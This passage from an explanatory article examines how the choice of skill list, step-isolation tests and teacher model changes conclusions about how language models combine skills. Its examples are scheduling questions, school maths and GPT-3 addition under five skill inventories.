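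The tests of isolated steps don't settle the question either. The team concludes that they overestimate what a model can do in a full problem, but on 61 date and time questions all six models did better than their scores on the separate steps would predict if errors were independent. Each question requires a unit conversion, two duration calculations, another conversion and an answer in a set format. In isolation, Qwen2.5 7B got 70 per cent of unit conversions right, 71 per cent of duration calculations and 70 per cent of formatting steps. With independent errors, it should solve about 17 per cent of the full questions, but it solved 67 per cent without help.

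Some steps may be harder to understand out of context, or these questions may contain easier steps than average. The school maths results show a clearer problem. The models got only 11 to 29 per cent of the isolated steps for "extracting quantitative data from text" right, yet solved 78 to 94 per cent of the full problems. Solving a word problem requires finding the numbers in it, so the isolated tests seem to miss abilities that the models have. A gap between the two kinds of test is therefore weak evidence about how well models combine skills.

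The diagnosis also depends on the length of the skill list. The team tried lists of 5, 10, 20 and 40 skills. One question gives two people's free times (11 to 12:30 and 2:30 to 4:30 for Brandon, 9 to 11:30 and 4:30 to 5 for Levi) and asks how many half-hour meetings are possible, starting on the hour or half hour. The first step is to find when both are free, which is from 11 to 11:30, and the second is to find the possible slots. Suppose a model succeeds only when it has the answers to both steps. The method treats repeats of the same skill as one, so the diagnosis would be:

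| Skills in the list | Label of the first step | Label of the second step | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Duration arithmetic | Duration arithmetic | One weak skill |
| 10 | Enumerating scheduling slots | Enumerating scheduling slots | One weak skill |
| 20 | Overlap of time intervals | Counting slots under constraints | Two skills that fail together |
| 40 | Finding overlapping free times | Counting feasible meeting slots | Two skills that fail together |

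With ten skills, even writing out the answer in the required format falls under "enumerating scheduling slots", so the entire question involves a single skill. In the team's main results, which used 20 skills, the combination of overlap and slot counting was among the most frequent bottlenecks, with 49 to 66 cases per model. If the other questions change labels in the same way, one of the main findings about combining skills would become a finding about one weak skill under the shorter lists.

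The team chose 20 skills for dates and times, 40 for school maths and 20 for harder maths. It wanted lists that covered most steps, spread them fairly evenly, had few near-duplicates and seemed neither too broad nor too specific. These criteria are sensible for a readable list, but none concerns the models under test. Changing the teacher also changes the result somewhat. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the teacher on the date and time questions, an average of 3.7 of each model's five most frequent bottlenecks stayed the same. That is fairly good agreement, and many of the differences involved closely related skills.

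### Addition under five inventories

Sums show how far the verdicts can diverge. The second row uses Wei and colleagues' division by length, and the other four are the inventories from the example of 347 + 415:

| Inventory | Did addition emerge suddenly? | Does a correct new sum show composition? |
|---|---|---|
| One skill, addition | Yes, in GPT-3 models scored on whole sums | No, because there is only one skill |
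| One skill for each length of sum | Yes, at 13 billion weights for three digits and at 175 billion for four and five | No, because a longer sum is a new skill |
| One skill per digit of the answer | No, because accuracy per digit rises smoothly | Hardly, because every sum uses the same skills |
| Adding without and with a carry | Only on sums with a carry, and only if models learn to carry suddenly | Yes, if the training sums had one carry and the new sum has two |
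| Table of memorised sums | Each entry appears at once, but the share of sums stored can grow smoothly | No, because the table has no entry for a new sum |

Larger GPT-3 models are better at adding than smaller ones under all five inventories, since they do better on both whole sums and single digits. Under all five, one training run per size is also too few to tell at what size an ability appears, because repeated runs give different answers, however a researcher groups those answers into skills. The choice of inventory does affect whether addition emerged suddenly, how many times it emerged and whether a particular sum is a new combination. Evidence can still rule out an inventory. If a model trains on a third of all three-digit sums and then gets nearly all the others right, it can't be relying on a table of whole sums.
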